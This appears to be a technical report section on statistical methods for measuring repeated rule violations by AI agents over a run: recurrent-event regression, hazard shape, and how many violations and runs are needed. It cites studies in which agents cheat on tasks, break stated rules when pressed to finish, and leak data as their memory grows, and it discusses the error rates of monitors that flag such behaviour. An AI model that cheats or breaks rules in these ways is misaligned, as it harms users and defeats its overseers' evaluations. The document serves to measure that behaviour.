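Regression models for repeated events differ mainly in which runs they compare when a violation happens. All of them can start from rows like these, where each violation closes one row and opens the next:

| Run | Start | Stop | Violation | Violation number | Steps since last violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
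| 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 13 | 70 | 1 | 4 | 57 |
| 1 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 65 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

For a first row, the last column counts from the start of the run.

Analysts often ignore late events because few subjects have them, but they can easily forget to remove the follow-up time after the last event they keep. If the developer kept only the first three violations in each run, Run 1's rows would have to end at step 13. Keeping the later rows would add 87 steps in which the data could not record a violation. Debian's *bladder.Rd*, the notes to a version of the bladder cancer data, calls this a common programming mistake and reports that it adds false follow-up time for 12 patients.

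#### Andersen–Gill

*Cox's Regression Model for Counting Processes* (Andersen and Gill, 1982) extended the Cox model to events that can happen more than once. The formula is unchanged, but a run stays at risk for as long as it is observed, however many violations it has already had. The basic model assumes that earlier violations do not affect the hazard, except through covariates such as the number of violations so far. It is used to estimate how a covariate affects the overall rate of violations.

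The Andersen–Gill model's ordinary standard errors are too small if violations cluster within runs for reasons the covariates do not capture. Robust standard errors correct this by treating the run rather than the row as the independent unit. In the bladder cancer trial, the drug thiotepa had a hazard ratio of 0.63, with an Andersen–Gill interval of 0.40 to 0.99. A related model that allows for any pattern of correlation gave the same estimate, but its interval of 0.38 to 1.04 includes 1, the value for no effect.

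The Andersen–Gill model is the most common choice in medicine. *Systematic review of methods used in prediction models with recurrent event data* found it in 50.5% of 301 papers, compared with 38.5% for frailty models and 13.6% for Prentice–Williams–Peterson models.

#### Prentice–Williams–Peterson

Prentice, Williams and Peterson (1981), in *On the Regression-Analysis of Multivariate Failure Time Data*, proposed giving each successive event its own baseline hazard. A run is at risk of its second violation only after its first, and of its third only after its second. The hazard of violation number j can use either of two clocks:

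Total time: hⱼ(t) = h₀ⱼ(t) × exp(β × x(t))

Gap time: hⱼ(t) = h₀ⱼ(t − tⱼ₋₁) × exp(β × x(t))

Here tⱼ₋₁ is the step of the previous violation. Both versions allow the risk to change after each violation. The total-time model estimates how a covariate affects the risk of the next violation at a given step of the run, among runs with the same number of violations so far. The gap-time model estimates the same effect at a given number of steps since the last violation.

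Comparing only runs with the same history can hide part of a covariate's effect. In Amorim and Cai's second data set, infants' estimated rate of respiratory infection was 5.2 times that of older children in the Andersen–Gill model but 3.6 times in the total-time model. The second estimate is probably lower because infants have more early infections and the total-time model adjusts for them.

#### Wei–Lin–Weissfeld

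Wei, Lin and Weissfeld's 1989 model analyses the time from the start of the run to the first violation, to the second, and so on. It treats every run as at risk of every violation from step 1, so a run counts as at risk of its fourth violation before it has had its first. The model makes no assumption about how earlier violations affect later ones. A developer can use it to check whether a covariate delays the fourth violation, but that delay may only reflect a later first violation. *Repeated events survival models* (Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef, 2006) leaves the model out of its comparison because earlier research had largely discredited it for repeated events.

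#### What the choice does to the coding example

The first-violation Cox model in the previous section gave stuck runs a hazard 4.35 times that of other runs. For each repeated-event model, the table shows the estimate and the runs compared at step 12, when Run 1 has its second violation.

| Model | Runs at risk of Run 1's second violation | Hazard ratio for stuck runs |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen–Gill | All ten at step 12 | 1.73 |
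| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, total time | Run 1 only | 4.35 |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, gap time | Runs 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, each two steps after its first violation | 1.77 |
| Wei–Lin–Weissfeld | All ten at step 12 | 1.92 |

The Andersen–Gill estimate is lower partly because Run 1 broke the rule at step 70 without being stuck, while four stuck runs did not. The total-time estimate does not change, because there is no other run to compare with Run 1 at steps 12, 13 or 70. Models with a separate baseline for each violation number need many runs with repeat violations. All four estimates lie well within the first-violation model's interval of 0.4 to 46, so the differences between them mean little.

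#### Shared frailty

A shared-frailty model uses the same risk set as the Andersen–Gill model. The frailty Z, which varied between tasks earlier in this report, now varies between runs. The model assumes that, for a given Z, earlier violations do not affect the risk of later ones. It estimates how much runs differ in risk and how a covariate affects the hazard in a run with a given Z.

If the hazard is constant at 8/900 per step and the multipliers have a variance of 1, the estimated multiplier is 2.6 for Run 1, which had four violations, and 0.5 for Run 8, which reached step 100 with none.

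### Rising with step number or jumping after a violation

Violations can become more frequent late in a run for two reasons. The risk may rise with each step whether or not a violation has already occurred, or each violation may raise the risk of another. Shorter runs would help in the first case, and stopping or resetting the agent after a violation would help in the second.

When time is measured from the start of the run, a jump in the hazard after the first violation can look like a gradual rise. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% per step until the first violation and 2% per step afterwards. Neither rate depends on the step number, but by step 100, 39% of runs have had a violation, so the average rate across all runs has more than doubled, from 0.5% to 1.1%.

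Gap time restarts the clock after each violation, so a hazard that rises steadily over the run can look as if it jumped because of a violation. Suppose the hazard at each step is 0.02% multiplied by the step number, regardless of earlier violations. It averages 0.11% over the first ten steps of a run and 1.3% over the ten steps after a violation at step 60. An analyst who used only gap time might conclude that the violation had multiplied the hazard by about 12.

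The way to separate them is to compare runs at the same step, some with an earlier violation and some without. Any remaining difference between those groups is a jump, while a rise that appears within each group is an effect of the step number. The total-time model makes this comparison if it has enough runs. A regression with one row per step can do it more simply by including both clocks:

ln(−ln(1 − h(t))) = a + b × ln t + c × (any earlier violation) + d × (violation in the last three steps)

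Here b measures the trend over the run, c a lasting change after the first violation, and d a short burst. For the ten coding runs, the raw rates suggest a burst:

| Situation | Violations | Steps | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation yet | 5 | 665 | 0.75% |
| One to three steps after the last violation | 2 | 21 | 9.5% |
| More than three steps after the last violation | 1 | 214 | 0.47% |

Both violations in the middle row come from Run 1, and they disappear if the developer counts steps 10, 12 and 13 as one event.

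### When risky runs look like jumps

Even a comparison at the same step does not prove that one violation causes another. Runs with an earlier violation are more likely to be the risky ones. With gamma frailties of variance v, the expected hazard in a run with N violations so far is

h₀(t) × (1 + v × N) / (1 + v × H₀(t))

where H₀(t) is the cumulative hazard of a run with Z = 1. If v = 1 and H₀ = 0.1, the expected hazard is 0.91 times h₀(t) before the first violation and 1.82 times just after it. The hazard in the run itself has not changed. The violation has only given the analyst a reason to think that this run is a risky one.

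Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef tested how well different models handle this. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 subjects in which a treatment multiplied the hazard by 0.37. In some data sets the subjects differed in risk, in some each event raised the risk of the next, and in some both happened. The table shows their average estimates, converted to hazard ratios.

| Model | Subjects differ | Events raise later risk | Both |
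|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen–Gill | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, total time | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, gap time | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Shared frailty | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Conditional frailty | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Robust standard errors do not solve this problem, because the estimates themselves are biased. The shared-frailty model also found differences between subjects in every data set where only the events raised the risk.

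The researchers recommend the conditional frailty model, which combines a multiplier for each subject, called the frailty, with a separate gap-time baseline for each event number. In a trial of cystic fibrosis patients, the hazard of a lung flare-up seemed to depend on how many the patient had already had, but little of that dependence remained once the model included frailty.

The models may work less well for agents that rarely break rules. When Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef made events ten times rarer, the 95% intervals contained the true treatment effect less than 80% of the time, and the estimated spread of frailties was often badly wrong. They also kept the simulated hazards constant over time, so the study does not show how well the models distinguish a jump in the hazard from a gradual rise.

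### Errors that follow errors

Agent logs show strong clustering, at least for ordinary mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These are errors in doing the task, not rule violations, and the figures combine runs of very different difficulty. Differences between runs could in principle explain the whole contrast. Suppose 4.4% of software steps came from runs where each step had a 66% chance of being wrong, and the rest from runs where each step had a 2% chance. The next step would then be wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, even if no error caused another.

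That is an extreme mixture, and the logs contain some evidence that errors cause further errors. A language model judge classified each mistake as new or a consequence of an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. But a second judge's labels agreed only moderately well with the first's, and a judge can easily label a mistake as a consequence of an earlier one when it merely came later. Rahman and colleagues did not fit a recurrent-event model. One with a multiplier for each run would help show how much of the thirteenfold contrast remains among equally difficult runs.

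For rule violations, even a much smaller jump would matter. If the hazard were 0.1% per step before the first violation and 4% per step over the next ten, about a third of first violations would be followed by another within those ten steps.

### Violations over a stream of tasks

Some agents keep a memory from one task to the next, so their violations can accumulate over months. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 1,867 emails from one Enron employee's mailbox and plotted the cumulative number of unsafe replies for agents with different kinds of memory and for one without memory.

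The agents with memory had more violations, but the curve for the agent without memory also rose. The researchers warn against reading these curves as evidence that growing memory makes an agent less safe. The emails, which ran from January 2000 to August 2001, became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

Only an upward bend would suggest a rising rate, but more sensitive emails could also produce one. A widening gap between the two curves would be ambiguous too, because memory may do more harm when the emails are sensitive. Each curve also follows a single stream, whereas a mean cumulative function averages many runs.

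Al-Tawaha and colleagues held the tasks constant by giving the agents the same 40 test emails after every 200 interactions, using a read-only copy of the memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the agent without memory answered the same email safely. On two invented email streams, the rate of these violations generally rose as memory grew, reaching about 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old messages. It stayed at about 10% to 20% for a design that favoured recent messages.

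The language model judge makes these rates too high. In an audit, a human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory. One type of error may also create a trend, although the researchers argue that such errors raise the whole curve evenly and so cannot. In this type, the judge misclassified a user's own information as a leak from someone else. The agent can retrieve that information only once it is in memory, so this error could become more common as memory grows.

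A second experiment did not use the judge. It planted unique fake credentials and checked automatically whether the agent exposed them. The violation rate rose with the amount of stored text in all seven combinations of model and platform. Each rate came from 20 test tasks, so GPT-5.4's peak of 10% on one platform was two violations.

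## How many violations are needed to tell flat from rising

The ten coding runs gave an estimated shape of k = 1.53, with an interval too wide to rule out a flat hazard. If the true shape was 1.53, a test based on five violations had about a 16% chance of detecting the rise. The developer would have needed about 44 violations to raise that chance to 80%. A developer can do this calculation before running any tests, using the size of trend that matters and a rough guess at how often the agent breaks the rule.

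### Why clean runs add so little

Suppose violations are rare and every run has the same budget of T steps, so nearly all runs reach the budget. Choosing the best scale for each k reduces the Weibull log-likelihood to

ℓ = d ln k − k Σ ln(T/tᵢ) + constant

where d is the number of violations and the sum covers only the runs that contain one. The slope is zero at

k̂ = d / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

The number of runs no longer appears in the formula for k̂. Suppose violations at steps 10, 35, 55, 75 and 90 came from 100 runs, and the other 95 reached step 100. The sum is 4.34, so k̂ is 5/4.34, or 1.15. (The ten coding runs gave a higher estimate because their exposure shrank over the run.) With the same five violations in 1,000 runs, k̂ would still be 1.15. The extra 900 clean runs would lower the estimated violation rate from 5% to 0.5%, but they would add almost no information about the trend, because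 a flat and a rising hazard with the same total risk are equally likely to produce a clean run.

Cox regression has the same property. In the simulations in Hsieh and Lavori's *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates* (2000), censored observations did not add to the test's power (its chance of detecting a real effect).

The curvature of the log-likelihood is −d/k², where d is the number of violations, so the standard error of ln k̂ is about 1/√d. Halving the standard error takes four times as many violations. For the ten coding runs, this rule gives an interval for k of 0.6 to 3.7, close to the 0.7 to 3.3 from the full fit, even though half of those runs contained a violation.

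With few violations, a chi-squared interval is more accurate. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* gives it for the power-law process, which has the same likelihood when violations are rare. The limits are

k̂ × χ²(0.025; 2d) / 2d and k̂ × χ²(0.975; 2d) / 2d

where the χ² terms are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a chi-squared distribution with 2d degrees of freedom. For the five violations in 100 runs, the interval is 0.37 to 2.36. ReliaWiki's own version divides by 2(d − 1), which is right if the analyst has first multiplied k̂ by (d − 1)/d to correct its bias. Using that divisor with the uncorrected estimate would make both limits 25% too high when d is 5.

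The runs can have different step budgets. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, pools the Military Handbook test over several machines by comparing each failure time with its own machine's end time. The test remains valid when each machine has a flat rate, even if the rates differ between machines. In the worked example, six failures on three machines observed for 20, 30 and 10 units of time give p = 0.58. The same data give a k̂ of 1.35, with an interval of about 0.5 to 2.6. A developer could pool tasks with budgets of 50 and 200 steps in the same way.

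### The number needed for each shape

A test at the 5% level rejects a flat hazard when ln k̂ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of that, the true ln k has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors from zero. Setting ln k equal to 2.80/√d and solving for d gives

d = 7.85 / (ln k)²

| True shape k | Violations needed, Weibull fit | Violations needed, split-half count |
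|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 237 | 467 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 90 |
| 2 | 17 | 29 |

A falling hazard with k = 0.5 takes as many violations to detect as a rising one with k = 2, because ln 0.5 and ln 2 differ only in sign. For 90% power, 10.5 replaces 7.85 in the formula, and detecting a shape of k = 1.5 then takes 64 violations. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for rising hazards. With k = 2, 17 violations give 77% power under the exact chi-squared test, rather than 80%.

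The last column is for an analyst who only counts the violations in each half of the budget. With k = 1.5, 65% fall in the second half. Telling 65% from 50% takes 90 violations, nearly twice as many as the Weibull fit, because the count doesn't use where in each half a violation came. But a label that is ten steps late rarely moves a violation into the other half, so the simple count may be worth the extra violations if a judge can place them only roughly.

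A confidence interval for k from 1.01 to 2.2 rules out a flat hazard but leaves the developer unsure whether the trend is large enough to matter. *A sample size planning approach* suggests also requiring the lower confidence limit to exceed a set fraction, such as half, of the smallest effect that matters. If the true k is 1.5, applying this rule to ln k with a fraction of half requires a lower limit for k above 1.22, which takes 191 violations. To distinguish the shapes of two agents, one with k = 1 and the other with k = 1.5, the developer needs about 96 violations from each.

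A developer who doesn't know the violation rate can keep starting runs until there are enough violations. Every run that has started must then continue to its end. If the developer stops all of them at the 48th violation, the data will include violations from early in those runs but miss many of the later ones. Stopping as soon as the interval excludes 1 is worse, because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5%.

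### Converting violations to runs

The number of runs needed is the number of violations divided by the violation rate per run. Observing 48 violations takes 960 runs at a rate of 5% and 6,000 runs at 0.8%.

Some current agents have rates that low. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, includes how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Rates vary much more on Unfinished-Bench, the set of office tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the software kept sending agents back to work, Lee and colleagues found rates from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

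| Agent and test | Violation rate per run | Runs for k = 1.2 | Runs for k = 1.5 | Runs for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating | 0.8% | 29,600 | 6,000 | 2,130 |
| GLM 5.3, office tasks | 1.0% | 23,700 | 4,800 | 1,700 |
| Invented agent | 5% | 4,740 | 960 | 340 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, cheating | 8.0% | 2,960 | 600 | 213 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheating | 18.6% | 1,270 | 258 | 91 |

These are rates per run, so they give neither the hazard per step nor the timing of the violations.

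Unfinished-Bench has 194 runs for each model and condition, so GLM 5.3's rate corresponds to two violations, too few to estimate a shape. Under persistence, models broke rules that the user had stated directly in 8.5% of runs, about 16 per model, which is just enough to detect a k of 2. The 174 violations by gpt-oss-120b are enough to detect a k of about 1.24. The formula is only rough at such a high rate, but it errs on the cautious side, because the standard error of ln k̂ is only about 0.78/√d without any censoring.

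Pooling all 12 models gives 1,016 violations of document rules, in theory enough to detect a k of 1.09. But the models' rates differ so much that pooling them, like mixing tasks, would make the combined hazard fall even if each model's hazard were flat.

Gray Swan's figures are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval that wide and would contain about six violations. With six violations, an analysis can reliably tell a rising rate from a flat one only if the shape parameter is above 3.

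An average rate also doesn't show which scenarios produce the violations. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios, its rate there would be 20%. Of the 6,000 runs in the table, 5,760 would be on scenarios that never produce a violation, and 240 runs of the remaining scenario would yield just as many violations. The estimated shape would apply only to that scenario.

### When reruns repeat the same violation

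The 1/√d rule assumes that violations are independent, but violations from reruns of the same task may not be. If the coding agent usually discovers around step 60 that a test contradicts the specification, ten reruns might produce ten violations soon after that step, which together provide little more information about timing than one.

A rough correction multiplies the required number of violations by

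1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of violations per task and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of their times. With ten violations per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. A shape of 1.5 then takes about 178 violations instead of 48.

The same formula applies to the violation rate, with m as the number of reruns per task and ρ as the correlation between their outcomes. The two correlations can be very different. For example, if violations are more common on some tasks than others but those on each task come at unrelated steps, the estimated rate becomes much less certain while k̂ is hardly affected.

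Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, ran four models on three operations tasks, such as bringing a record store under its size limit without deleting records on legal hold. Each model attempted each task 16 times per condition. With software that pushed the agents to finish, 112 of 192 runs contained a violation. If those violations were independent, they would be enough to detect a k of 1.3. But there are about nine for each combination of model and task, and if their timing within a combination had a correlation of 0.3, all 112 would provide only as much information as about 32 independent violations. The smallest detectable k would then be about 1.6, and the estimate would cover only three tasks.

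Reruns can be even less informative when the agent's output is nearly deterministic, which Zhao lists among the likely causes of correlated runs. If the model produces identical text every time, ten reruns provide no more information than one.

The developer should also choose the number of reruns before seeing the results. Rerunning only the tasks that look interesting could bias the estimated shape, just as selecting tasks by their outcomes does in METR-style data.

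Differences in risk between tasks (frailty) also lower the apparent k, though not by much when violations are rare. With a 5% violation rate and gamma frailties of variance 5, which puts most of the risk in a small share of tasks, a true k of 1.5 would look like about 1.4, and the number of violations needed would rise from 48 to about 68.

### False and missed violations

Language model judges sometimes flag a violation where there is none. If these false alarms fall evenly over the run, they look like violations with a flat hazard and pull the estimate towards 1. The average of ln(T/t) is 1/k for genuine violations and 1 for evenly spread false ones. When a share f of the labelled violations is false, the apparent shape is therefore given by

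1/k(apparent) = (1 − f)/k + f

| Share of labels that are false | Apparent k if the true k is 1.5 | Labels needed | Apparent k if the true k is 2 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 48 | 2.00 | 17 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 62 | 1.82 | 22 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 112 | 1.54 | 43 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 237 | 1.33 | 95 |

If 30% of the labels are false and the true k is 2, an analyst needs about 43 labelled violations instead of 17 to reject a flat hazard. More data would make that rejection possible, but the estimate of k would still settle at 1.54. A forecast for runs four times as long would then multiply the cumulative hazard by about 8, when the true factor is 16.

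The judge has to be more accurate when violations are rarer. If an agent breaks the rule in 0.8% of runs, a judge that wrongly flags one clean run in 290 makes 30% of the violation labels false.

Missed violations do less damage if the judge is equally likely to miss them at any step. They shrink the sample without changing its shape. A judge that misses 10% of violations raises the requirement for k = 1.5 from 48 genuine violations to 54. (The estimate is biased if the judge misses the first violation in a run and catches a later one.)

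A judge that misses some violations is therefore better for estimating a trend than one that raises false alarms. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, made a similar choice when it used a language model monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, used examples that people had identified to estimate the share of cheating the monitor missed, and treated the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

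People can also read the flagged logs and remove the false flags. In the example where 0.8% of runs have a violation and 30% of flags are false, 6,000 runs would produce about 69 flags. Reading 69 logs is far less work than running thousands more tests.

### Detecting the effect of a covariate

To find out whether an instruction or a failed repair changes the hazard, the developer needs a different formula. According to *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld's sample size formula* (2026), Schoenfeld proposed it for the Cox model in 1983. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

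D = 7.85 / (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

where D is the number of violations in both groups together, p is the share of runs in one group and HR is the hazard ratio.

Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 with equal groups takes 66 violations, or 1,320 runs at a 5% violation rate. If only a tenth of the runs are in one group, it takes 182 violations. For a covariate that changes during a run, p is roughly the share of exposure in which it is present. The derivation assumes the covariate has no effect when calculating the information in the data, so the formula is less accurate for large hazard ratios.

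Medical researchers convert events to patients the same way we convert violations to runs, by dividing the number of events needed by the share of patients expected to have one. *Association of antiretroviral regimen changes and tuberculosis preventive therapy with all-cause mortality* planned for a hazard ratio of 2.28, which requires about 46 deaths, or 302 patients if 15.25% die as expected. A smaller effect requires far more events. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* planned a heart-failure trial around a hazard ratio of about 0.85, which requires 1,156 events, or over 2,100 patients if 54% of them have one.

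For a continuous covariate, such as message length, the variance of the covariate replaces p × (1 − p). Detecting a hazard ratio of 2 per standard deviation then takes 17 violations.

That figure is for a single covariate chosen in advance. An analyst who searches the logs for anything that predicts a violation needs more events. *Computing Power and Sample Size for the False Discovery Rate* gives an example with 10,000 genes, 1% of which have a hazard ratio of 2 per standard deviation. Finding 80% of those genes at a false discovery rate of 10% takes 37 events. This is only about twice the number needed for a single covariate, even though each test has to pass a significance threshold of about 0.0009 instead of 0.05.

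### Zero violations and very low rates

A test with no violations still puts an upper limit on the violation rate. If the rate is p per run, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

The commercial model in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* had no violations in 48 runs without the added pressure to finish. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its violation rate in that setting is about 6%. With the pressure, it broke a rule in 27.1% of runs, so a limit from one setting doesn't apply to another. All 48 runs came from three tasks, so the 6% limit holds at best for those tasks.

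Clean runs also don't show whether the hazard is flat or rising, which matters when a developer extrapolates to longer runs. Suppose 300 clean runs of 100 steps show that the risk of a violation is below 1% per run. For a 400-step run, the upper limit on the risk would be about 4% with a flat hazard, 15% with k = 2 and 47% with k = 3.

Competing curves are hard to tell apart when agents are very reliable, even if some failures occur. Distinguishing Weibull from log-logistic curves at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, according to a rough estimate in the January 2026 analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data.

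The estimate is about right for telling a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%, which takes roughly 10,000 tasks and about 20 failures. It is too low for failure rates near 0.01%, the analysis's example, because 20,000 tasks would produce only about two failures at that rate.

### Checking a design by simulation

The formulas leave out early finishes, differences between tasks and labelling errors when these occur together. A simulation can include all of them:

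1. Choose the number of tasks, the reruns per task and the step budget. Take the violation rate, the rate of clean finishes and the judge's error rates from a small pilot.
2. Draw a multiplier Z for each task from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v. Try several values of v, because a pilot rarely pins it down.
3. For each run, draw a random number E from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Its violation time is λ × (E/Z)^(1/k), rounded up to a whole step. Adjust λ until the share of runs with a violation matches the pilot.
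4. Draw a step at which the run would finish cleanly. Keep whichever comes first: the violation, the clean finish or the budget.
5. Delete some violations, add some false ones and shift the rest by a few steps, as the judge would.
6. Fit the model planned for the real logs and note whether the interval for k excludes 1.
7. Repeat this 1,000 times with k = 1, then 1,000 times with the smallest k that would change a decision.

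The interval should exclude 1 in about 5% of the data sets with k = 1. If it excludes 1 in 15% of them, the planned analysis probably fails to account for differences between tasks or correlation between reruns, and it needs to be changed before the developer looks at its power. The power is the share of data sets with the larger k in which the interval lies above 1. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

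The formulas give a reasonable starting size, which simulation can then refine. *A sample size planning approach* starts with the size from Schoenfeld's formula and increases it until the simulated trials meet their targets. When increasing the size for agent logs, adding tasks is usually better than adding reruns, because new tasks produce violations that don't just repeat earlier ones. But each task still needs at least a few reruns, because without them a changing hazard looks the same as differences between tasks.

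### Getting more violations from the same budget

A developer can get more violations by lengthening the runs. When violations are rare, doubling the step budget multiplies the expected number per run by 2ᵏ. Suppose an agent with k = 1.5 breaks the rule in 5% of 100-step runs. Collecting 48 violations takes 960 runs of 100 steps, or 96,000 steps. With 200-step runs, it takes about 356 runs, or 71,000 steps. If the hazard were flat, both run lengths would take about the same total number of steps.

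Longer runs also provide data on later steps, so the developer doesn't have to extrapolate to them. But they can cost more even if they use fewer steps in total. If the context grows by the same amount at each step and the model reads all of it every time, the model reads about four times as much text in a run of 200 steps as in a run of 100. It would then read about 50% more text in the 356 long runs than in the 960 short ones. Storing and reusing earlier computation reduces this cost. Raising the step limit doesn't help if the agent usually finishes before step 100.

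Using more tempting tasks can save far more runs. Collecting 48 violations takes about 110 runs at Unfinished-Bench's average rate of 43.6% for document rules under persistence, compared with 4,800 at GLM 5.3's rate of 1.0%. But the agent's hazard may have a different shape on tasks it cannot complete honestly than on ordinary work.

Pressure to finish can change the shape of the hazard as well as its level, because any violations that Unfinished-Bench's reminders cause come only after the agent first tries to stop. Lee and colleagues found 19 violations that occurred only under persistence for DeepSeek V4 Pro with document rules, and 15 of them came after a reminder. For Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next with rules stated by the user, 85% of such violations came before any reminder. A rising hazard for DeepSeek V4 Pro might therefore reflect the timing of the reminders rather than the length of the run.

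Probing at fixed depths is often the most efficient method, because the developer can prepare a clean history once and reuse it, so each probe takes a few steps instead of a whole run. It still takes a similar number of violations to detect a given difference. To tell a 10% violation rate at step 10 from a 20% rate at step 100, the developer needs about 200 probes at each depth, which produce about 60 violations in total. If the rates are 1% and 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 probes at each depth, which produce about 70 violations.

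Placing the probes far apart reduces the number of violations needed. With k = 1.5, the hazard at step 100 is 3.2 times the hazard at step 10. If the rates at the two depths are 1% and 3.2%, about 680 probes at each depth are enough, and they produce about 28 violations, compared with the 48 that ordinary logs would need. But probing at only two depths misses any change between them, so an agent whose risk peaks at step 50 could look steady. Probes also fix how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule, so forecasting the risk of a real run still requires logs that show how often such opportunities arise.
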